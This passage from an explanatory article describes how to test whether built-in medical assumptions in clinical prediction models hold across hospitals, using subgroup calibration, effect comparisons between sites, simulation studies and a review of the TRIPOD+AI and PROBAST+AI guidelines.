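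The invented asthma example shows why this helps. The table gives the ratio of actual to predicted deaths for the two models trained at hospital A.

| Patients | Model with the rule | Model without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hospital A, asthma | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Hospital B, everyone | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Hospital B, asthma | 1.71 | 3.00 |

Across all patients, the two models look equally good at each hospital. Among patients with asthma, the model with the rule predicts too many deaths at hospital A. At hospital B, both models predict too few, but the model with the rule is much closer to the actual number.

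This test can also need fewer patients than a comparison of average error. Suppose that for a rare diagnosis the prior gives a 15% risk of death, a model without it gives 20%, and the true risk is 20%. With about 250 patients who have the diagnosis, the gap between 15% and the observed death rate should reach two standard errors. Comparing the two models' squared errors takes about 1,000, because it is equivalent to testing whether the death rate is above or below the midpoint, 17.5%.

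Small groups are still a problem. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. To meet this for patients with asthma, hospital B would need at least 100 deaths among them. Since 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma and 18% of those die, it would need data on more than 5,500 pneumonia patients. Many studies are too small even without dividing patients into groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which 79% of published validation studies of COVID-19 models had fewer than 100 events.

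Developers with data from several hospitals can draw a calibration curve for each one and a prediction interval around the average curve. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) compares three ways to do this. A method that fits all the hospitals in a single model came closest to the true curves. Fitting each hospital separately and then combining the results gave the best prediction intervals.

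Even perfect calibration doesn't make a model suitable for every decision, as the asthma example showed.

### Comparing effects between hospitals

Developers can also fit a flexible additive model separately at each hospital, without the prior, and compare the curves for each input. A direction rule is in doubt if the curve at one hospital clearly runs the other way over a range that includes many patients. Bohlen and colleagues used this method to find that albumin's effect had opposite directions in Dresden and Boston.

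The equivalent test for a code hierarchy measures how far each code's death rate differs from its parent's at each hospital. The correlation of these differences between hospitals estimates ρ in the earlier formula for a second hospital. Noise lowers the estimate. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each code has 64 patients per hospital, chance adds as much variation as the real differences do. A true correlation of 0.75 would then appear as about 0.38, and developers who didn't correct for this would underestimate how much the hospitals have in common.

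This test can locate a problem that AUROC doesn't show, but not its cause. A reversed effect may reflect treatment, recording habits or a real difference between patients. Models fitted at different hospitals may also divide an effect differently between correlated inputs. For example, the effect might appear under lactate in one model and under acidic blood in another, although both give nearly the same predictions. An additive curve can also miss a prior that fails only in combination with another variable, such as a rule about age that is wrong for patients with cancer.

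### Simulating one difference at a time

When a prior fails at another hospital, developers often can't tell why, because patients, coding and measurement all differ. To isolate the cause, they can take records from one hospital, change only one of these factors, and check whether the model with the prior loses more accuracy than the model without it.

| Difference to simulate | Change to the test records | Prior that might fail |
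|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Include older or heavier patients more often | Drug equations fitted to healthy volunteers |
| Coding | Replace half of the specific codes with "unspecified" ones | Code hierarchy |
| Measurement | Delete half of the repeat laboratory tests | Decay of old values towards an average |
| Laboratory method | Shift every result by a fixed amount | Fixed normal ranges |
| Treatment policy | Generate new outcomes with a simulator | Rules about the direction of an effect |

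Pike ran a test of this kind by removing measurements from eICU records, though it was a test of inputs that reflect testing habits, not of a medical prior.

Researchers can also do the reverse and remove real differences between patients one at a time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The network had relied heavily on patient characteristics and hospital processes. Running the same comparison on a version with an anatomical prior would show whether the prior reduced this reliance.

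The patient mix can also lower AUROC without any fault in the model. In a study of 104 models for heart and blood vessel disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike and therefore harder to rank. Without this adjustment, developers could wrongly blame a prior for the whole drop.

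Simulation covers only the differences between hospitals that developers think of, and a prior may work under each one alone but fail when several occur together. Treatment policy is especially hard to simulate. Developers can easily delete a laboratory result from a record, but they can't tell from the record whether a patient with asthma who received intensive care would have survived without it. The simulator has to supply that outcome, and if its designers used the same medical assumptions as the prior, the prior will pass the test too easily.

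### What current guidelines cover

The usual standards for studies of clinical prediction models are TRIPOD+AI, which lists what researchers should report, and PROBAST+AI, which helps readers judge a model's quality and the risk of bias in its evaluation. Neither has an item that specifically calls for testing a built-in medical assumption.

In the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), Collins, Moons and colleagues list 27 items for researchers to report, including why they chose a type of model, every step in building it, and how they transformed its inputs. A study that used direction rules should therefore disclose them, but it could follow the checklist without training a version of the model that lacks them.

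Under the checklist, researchers should also describe how they handled any variation in a model's parameters and performance between hospitals or countries, which is close to comparing effects across sites. But they have to report results on variation in performance only "if examined". They should also report performance for important subgroups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. Patients whose predictions a prior changes could count as such a subgroup, but nothing in the checklist identifies them.

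The checklist refers readers to TRIPOD-Cluster for more detail on data from several hospitals. Debray and colleagues, who explain TRIPOD-Cluster, warn that a single-centre study can't directly show how well a model will work elsewhere. They discuss variation in general, not whether a particular prior caused it.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. The most relevant ones concern whether developers handled inputs appropriately and guarded against overfitting, and whether researchers measured performance properly, including calibration. None concerns variation between hospitals. Assessors can also rate an evaluation as having a low risk of bias without external validation if the developers used a large dataset and tested the model properly within it.

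A model with the asthma rule could therefore get a good rating at hospital A, where its overall calibration is perfect. PROBAST+AI separately rates whether a study's patients, inputs and outcomes suit the assessor's intended use, so an assessor at hospital B could raise a concern there, but only if they knew that A sends patients with asthma straight to intensive care. That may not be obvious from a table of patient characteristics. Moons and colleagues say that their questions are the minimum and that users can assess other aspects, so a reviewer could already ask for results with and without the prior at each hospital.
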